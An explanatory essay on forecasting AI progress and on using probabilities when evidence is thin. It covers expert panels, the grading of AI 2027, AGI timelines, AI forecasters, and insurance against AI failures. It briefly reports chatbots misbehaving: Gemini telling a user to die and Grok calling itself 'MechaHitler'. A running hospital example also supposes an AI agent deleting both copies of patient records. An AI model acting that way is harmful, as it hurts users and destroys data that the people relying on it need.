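The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions about AI every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A single expert's range therefore leaves out much of the spread in expert opinion.

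The panel has underestimated progress too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the experts forecast that the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14%, but models had already reached 33%. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025.

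Another question was about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task AI agents can complete. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

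The forecast wasn't wrong yet, but it allowed for only 18 more minutes of progress in over seven months. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. It would then have to slow to one doubling in more than two years to reach eight hours in 2030. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no single expert expected exactly that slowdown. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028, which implies a much smaller slowdown.

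Another group forecast benchmark scores more accurately. In a survey, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, forecast five benchmark scores and several other measures for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the true value 80% of the time.

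| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, cyber security competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% | 77% |
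| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Overall, about 78% of the intervals contained the result, but this is only weak evidence of almost perfect calibration because there were just seven results. The 111 people who gave an interval for revenue, for example, were all judged on the same number, so their answers can't show how often intervals of this kind are right.

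The participants mostly found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance, so the survey doesn't show that people who expect fast progress make better forecasts. The results also depend on the choice of questions, because a long benchmark trend is easier to forecast than public opinion.

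### How fast is reality following AI 2027?

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. The scenario contains many specific predictions, and its authors graded those for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

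They compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when they published, and they expected leading companies to reach $500 billion two months later. OpenAI was worth that much by October, six months after publication, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. On average, the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. According to a note from July 2026, overall progress was at about 75% of the predicted pace.

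The average depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors first averaged within each category. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. The result for coding time horizons depended on how they handled an error in one of their graphs. Progress was 66% as fast as the published graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model implied. The authors disclosed these choices, but they were grading their own predictions, and an outside grader could reasonably have reported anything from about 60% to 85%.

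Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that its largest company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 rather than 85%.

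The AI 2027 scenario can't be given a Brier score because it contains no probabilities. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors included details that were individually unlikely because concrete hypotheses are useful. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd says the scenario shows the most likely year, which the authors put earlier than their median. If so, events running somewhat behind the scenario would be about what they expected.

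### Too late and too early

In the 2025 survey, people correctly forecast the direction of two changes but were far off on their size. They expected American concern about technology to rise, and it did, but only by about an eighth as much as they forecast. They also expected AI revenue to roughly triple from the figure they were shown, and it rose more than sixfold.

A forecast can be far off on timing even when the eventual score is about right. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years before then. He also forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which AI passed by the end of 2025.

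Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had improved faster since 2024, but he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%, when a rise from 10% to 20% would have been a better comparison. He wrote the review partly to argue that people underestimate AI, so his choice of examples may favour that conclusion, but he included his own failures.

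Forecasts of when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems with a $1 million prize for each, seem to have been wrong in both directions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one in 2025. None did, but an AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm the result. If they do, the optimistic forecast was less than a year too early and the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

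Other optimists were less accurate. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, a forecast the same review judged mostly false. Todd thinks AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Claims like "smarter than any single person" are so vague that leaders and critics can easily disagree about whether they came true.

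### When will general AI arrive?

Nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) yet, and they vary widely. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that does better than nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

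If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%. The experts put three quarters of the 80% before 2065, which gives 60% by then, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

In July 2026, the forecast date on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Metaculus uses different definitions, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the definitions alone probably don't explain a gap of about 18 years.

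Some well-known forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed substantially. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a detailed forecast based on how much computing power AGI might need, which put its arrival most likely around the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers the original forecast about 20 years too late. That may well be right, but it measures the forecast against newer forecasts rather than AGI's actual arrival.

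The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

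Less than three months later, they made a much bigger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

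Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable. But METR's estimate was uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The August model may have been wrong, as its authors now think, or the true speed-up may be lower than 1.7 times. Either way, a date that can move by more than a year in three months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on the exact year.

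Most of the panel has changed its forecasts much less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its members twice forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an eight and agriculture is a nine. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Who has forecast AI failures?

Almost all of these forecasts are about what AI can do or how much money it makes. A hospital that wants to know how often its AI agent will fail needs forecasts of failures, and very few of those seem to have been scored for accuracy.

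The 2025 survey came closest. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in four areas during the year. OpenAI dropped one of the areas, persuasion, and raised its rating in the other three:

| Risk area | Median forecast of a rise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | 0.49 |
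| Acting autonomously | 65% | 0.12 |

The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to conclude that the forecasters had no skill. Epoch AI attributes the error on weapons mainly to forecasters underestimating how much language models could help people without expertise. The questions also measured OpenAI's judgement of what its models could do, and a company can raise a risk rating without anyone being harmed.

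*AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in ordinary use would no longer behave as badly as they had in 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters say this may be a counterexample, but they aren't sure because they had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some of this. Scoring forecasts of failures, like measuring failure rates, requires an agreed definition of failure.

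OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. These forecasts were more accurate, but they covered fairly common behaviour, not the chance of a single disaster.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but they may do little to settle disagreements about catastrophes. Suppose one person gave a catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, the odds that the second person had the better estimate rise by only about 1% (0.999/0.99). Questions about smaller and more frequent failures would be more useful. For example, if forecasters estimated the probability of a serious incident at each of 500 companies next year, researchers could start to check their calibration within a year, provided the companies reported the incidents.

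### AI systems as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts too. *ForecastBench*, by Zhang, Tetlock and their colleagues, compares them with people on a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. All the questions are about the future, so a model can't have read the answers during training.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on this benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable, which doesn't show that they are equally good. Its author, who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, believed a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

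AI systems have also done well in competitions. In September they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Rankings like this can be misleading because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a simpler Metaculus bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 people in spring 2026, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half.

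Metaculus also compares bots with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions and competed against the ten best bots. The professionals had won every comparison of this kind by then. This is better evidence than the cup because both sides answered the same questions, although the bots have probably improved since.

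Critics question the claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and tells forecasters the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse on these questions than the market price, and that none did reliably better. Superforecasters and AI systems could therefore get similar scores partly because both stay close to the same price. Good Judgment adds, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that most of the questions resolved so far have short time horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to stress the benchmark's limits, but this limit matters for long-range questions, such as those about AI in 2040.

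AI systems that make forecasts can get feedback faster than human forecasters can. A developer can give a system only the information available on some past date, ask it about events that have happened since, change its instructions and repeat the test thousands of times. The system then gets something like a weather forecaster's daily practice, as long as it didn't learn the outcomes in training. This method works only for kinds of events that have happened often, so it can't calibrate forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

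Decisions about AI also depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely the hospital is to lose its records if it gives the agent access to them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail the best people. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because if the hospital denies the agent access, nobody will find out what would have happened.

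## Should anyone state a precise probability when the evidence is thin?

A rough probability usually helps with a decision, but thin evidence rarely supports an estimate more precise than an order of magnitude. Critics say that a number with little evidence behind it, such as the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, is a guess that looks like a measurement. Defenders answer that people have to act anyway, and that a word like "unlikely" expresses the same guess less clearly.

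### Uncertainty without a number

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne producer knows roughly what share of bottles will burst in the cellar and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone starting a new kind of business has no set of similar cases to count. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

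John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in 1937 of questions such as the price of copper twenty years later and the obsolescence of a new invention. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes his conclusion: "We simply do not know."

A language model's rate of dose errors is like the bursting bottles, and an AI catastrophe before 2040 is more like Keynes's examples. The hospital's chance of losing its records is somewhere between the two, because staff can count failed backups but have little experience with the agent.

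People who say they have no idea how likely an event is still make choices that show something about how likely they think it is. Suppose they can buy a ticket that pays £100 if the price of copper doubles within twenty years. They would probably buy it for £1 and refuse it for £99, so they don't think the event is almost impossible or almost certain. But they may have no opinion about whether £30 is a good price.

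### A range of probabilities

When the evidence is thin, many philosophers would describe a person's belief with a range of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in this evidence makes 54% a better estimate than 18% for the chance that the next object is toothpaste.

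The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Joyce would represent such a belief with all the probabilities the evidence doesn't exclude, perhaps everything from 10% to 80%. Such a range differs from a confidence interval, which comes from data.

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would always have a precise probability. He imagines offering someone two bets, one right after the other, on an event such as rain tomorrow. The person knows about both bets in advance and cares only about money.

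| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Accepting both bets guarantees a $5 gain, so it makes no sense to reject both. If p is the probability of rain, the expected gain in dollars is 15 − 25p for bet A and 25p − 10 for bet B. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and bet B if p is above 40%. Anyone with a precise probability will therefore accept at least one.

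If the person's range is 10% to 80%, bet A's expected result runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and bet B's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Many rules for choosing with ranges allow the person to reject either bet. They may then reject both and miss out on the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The person could bet as if the probability were 45%, the middle of the range, but then they might as well have a precise probability. They could narrow the range to 60%–80% after rejecting bet A, but rejecting a bet is not evidence about the weather. They could also plan to accept bet B after rejecting bet A. Elga objects that bet B's payoffs are the same whether or not anyone offered bet A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to stick to the plan.

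In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend one of the rules Elga criticises, which is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected result.

That rule still seems to work in the example if the person thinks ahead. Once they have accepted bet A, rejecting bet B leaves a worst-case expected loss of $5, while accepting it guarantees a $5 gain. They can foresee this, so they accept both. The rule's main weakness is that it is very cautious. With the same range, it would reject a bet that wins $1,000 if it rains and loses $120 if it doesn't, because at a 10% chance of rain the expected loss is $8.

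The two bets therefore don't show that beliefs have to be precise. Even if Elga is right, his argument gives little support to published estimates. It allows two perfectly rational people with the same evidence to have different precise probabilities, so a forecaster's 3.7% could be rational without giving anyone else a reason to adopt it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities have a further problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

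P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1% chance of the disaster. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

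A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb expected its test to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one of its ingredients.

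For example, physicists calculated that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a particle that would convert the Earth into "strange matter". Their argument had about 30 steps, so even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there would be about a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an important flaw in the experts' safety argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to know. Their corrected limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw didn't make the collider look more dangerous.

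The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest part to estimate. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their illustration, which gives a total of just over 1 in a million. If they had used 1 in a million, the total would be about 1 in 500 million. The formula therefore can't give a precise total, because nobody knows this input precisely. But it shows that anyone who claims a risk of 1 in a billion needs some reason to expect safety even if the main argument fails.

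A second, independent argument can provide that reason. Ord and colleagues' main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's accelerator near Geneva. Its safety report gave three arguments about black holes. The first was that they would quickly evaporate, and the other two covered what would happen if they didn't.

The same calculation works for the hospital's records. The estimated chance of losing them was 1 in 50,000 per year if the backup was independent and 1 in 500 if the agent always deleted both copies. If there is a 5% chance that the second case applies, the overall chance is about 1 in 8,400 per year. Disconnecting the backup from the agent would lower that chance much more than a better estimate of how often backups fail on their own.

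The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. In another example from Ord and colleagues, it changes 10% to 10.001%.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Many published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are well above 1%, so critics question them for other reasons. The best-known criticism is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They accept probabilities for one-off events in principle, and largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defense of them, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. But they argue that nobody can justify the extinction estimates well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of them.

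Extinction by AI has no suitable reference class of past cases and no reliable theory from which to estimate its probability. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI risk depends on future technology and governance. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure very close to zero.

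Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't show which forecasters exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every event's true probability and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts from each to tell them apart with a logarithmic score.

That figure is so high because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck matters much more. If both answered the same questions, about 1,000 events with true probabilities below 1% would usually be enough. The rule of three gives a simpler check. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high.

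Exaggerated forecasts of rare events can be detected if there are hundreds of forecasts to check. This helps little with forecasts of extinction, because a good record on 300 bankruptcies would be weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement about AI.

They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and about 50 times the lower one. But this average is the forecaster's probability for the event, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

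An average can still poorly represent what the forecaster believes. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI but thought that single figure misleading because the uncertainty spanned several orders of magnitude. Publishing the whole distribution would show readers both the average and the disagreement behind it.

Critics have replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this is also a judgement about something that has never happened. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of probability estimates.

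*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough expert estimates are unavoidable when people have to make a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. It notes that the engineers who warned about Challenger had no large trials either. But they had the record of older boosters, which was much closer to what they needed than anything available for AI extinction. The essay also considers the worry that a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any precaution. It replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but those probabilities are disputed.

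Another reply is that numbers make it easier to see how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022. The invasion began 13 days later. This is a single example chosen afterwards, but it shows that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class. The forecasters found out within months whether they were right, which won't happen with forecasts for 2100.

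Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that no policy should depend on whether the risk is 1% or 3%. Their case for ignoring the numbers altogether is weaker, because they recommend policies that work across a range of possible risks, and somebody has to decide how wide that range is.

### What rounding costs

Vague language can also be dangerous. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

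Friedman and colleagues tested how much information such vagueness loses. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores, which are higher when forecasts are less accurate. The table shows the median increase across the questions.

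| Scale after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bins used by US intelligence | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.2% | 10% |
| Three bins, like low, medium and high confidence | 7.3% | 55% |
| Two bins, like "likely" and "unlikely" | 22% | 142% |

Superforecasters lost much more in percentage terms, partly because their original scores were so low. Using seven categories was nearly good enough for the average forecaster, but using only two or three lost a lot of information. For questions like these, the evidence clearly favours numbers over vague words.

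The study provides much less evidence about rare or unprecedented events. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and none of the questions ran for several years. The lowest of the seven equal bins covered probabilities from 0% to 14%. Rounding forecasts within this bin made superforecasters' scores 32% worse at the median, but very slightly improved the scores of forecasters as a whole. So the best forecasters could make useful distinctions among small probabilities, but most apparently couldn't.

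These results don't show that anyone can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, and the Brier score is a poor test of that ability. Changing a correct forecast of 1 in 1,000 to 7%, the middle of the lowest bin, would hardly affect the score but would multiply an insurer's estimate of its losses by 70.

### Deciding without a settled rate

People can often make a good decision without knowing the exact probability. Suppose that losing its records would cost the hospital £100 million, and that estimates of the chance run from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 per year. A safeguard that prevents nearly all such losses is worth buying if

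probability of loss > cost of safeguard / cost of loss.

| Safeguard | Cost per year | Worth buying if the yearly chance is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backup | £1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Buy |
| Human approval of large deletions | £50,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Depends on the estimate |
| Human approval of every command | £1 million | 1 in 100 | Don't buy |

Everyone whose estimate falls within the range should agree about the first and third safeguards. Better evidence would help only with the second, and for that decision the hospital needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 1 in 2,000.

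Likelihood bands that each cover a factor of ten, like those used in AI risk assessment, are often precise enough. If the true probability lies within the band, the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is wrong by at most a factor of about three. Bins of equal width don't work for rare events, because 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 both fall in the lowest one.

The hospital can also start with a limited trial and revise its estimate as data arrive. Suppose estimates of the rate of serious errors in the agent's summaries range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Staff first check 3,000 summaries before anyone uses them. If they find no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate falls to 1 in 1,000. The hospital can then reduce the checking in steps and return to full checking if errors appear.

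This approach works well for failures that staff can catch and correct, but not when the first failure is a disaster. It can also miss problems that appear only when thousands of hospitals use the same agent, or when attackers begin to consider it worth targeting. If the provider replaces the model, the hospital has to repeat at least some of the checks.

Insurers must either set a premium for an uncertain risk or refuse to cover it. If a failure would cost £1 million and its yearly chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a yearly premium that covers only the expected loss could be from £100 to £10,000. An insurer that charges £10,000 to be safe will lose the customers who think their own risk is low.

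The insurer also has to worry about many customers claiming at once. If 1,000 customers use the same model, one faulty update could bring 1,000 claims in a week, and premiums set for about ten claims a year would cover only a small part of the cost.

Some insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI-related claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to approve policy wording for this, although AIG said it had no plans to use it yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

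Some insurers sell narrow guarantees. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover developed by Armilla, a Canadian start-up, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The cover could pay out, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

An insurer can check a guarantee like this before selling it. With 400 independent test questions, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so a fall from 95% to 85% would be easy to detect. The insurer can also limit the payout and stop renewing policies for a model that gets worse. The hospital might therefore find insurance against a rise in its dose errors but not against the agent wiping its records.
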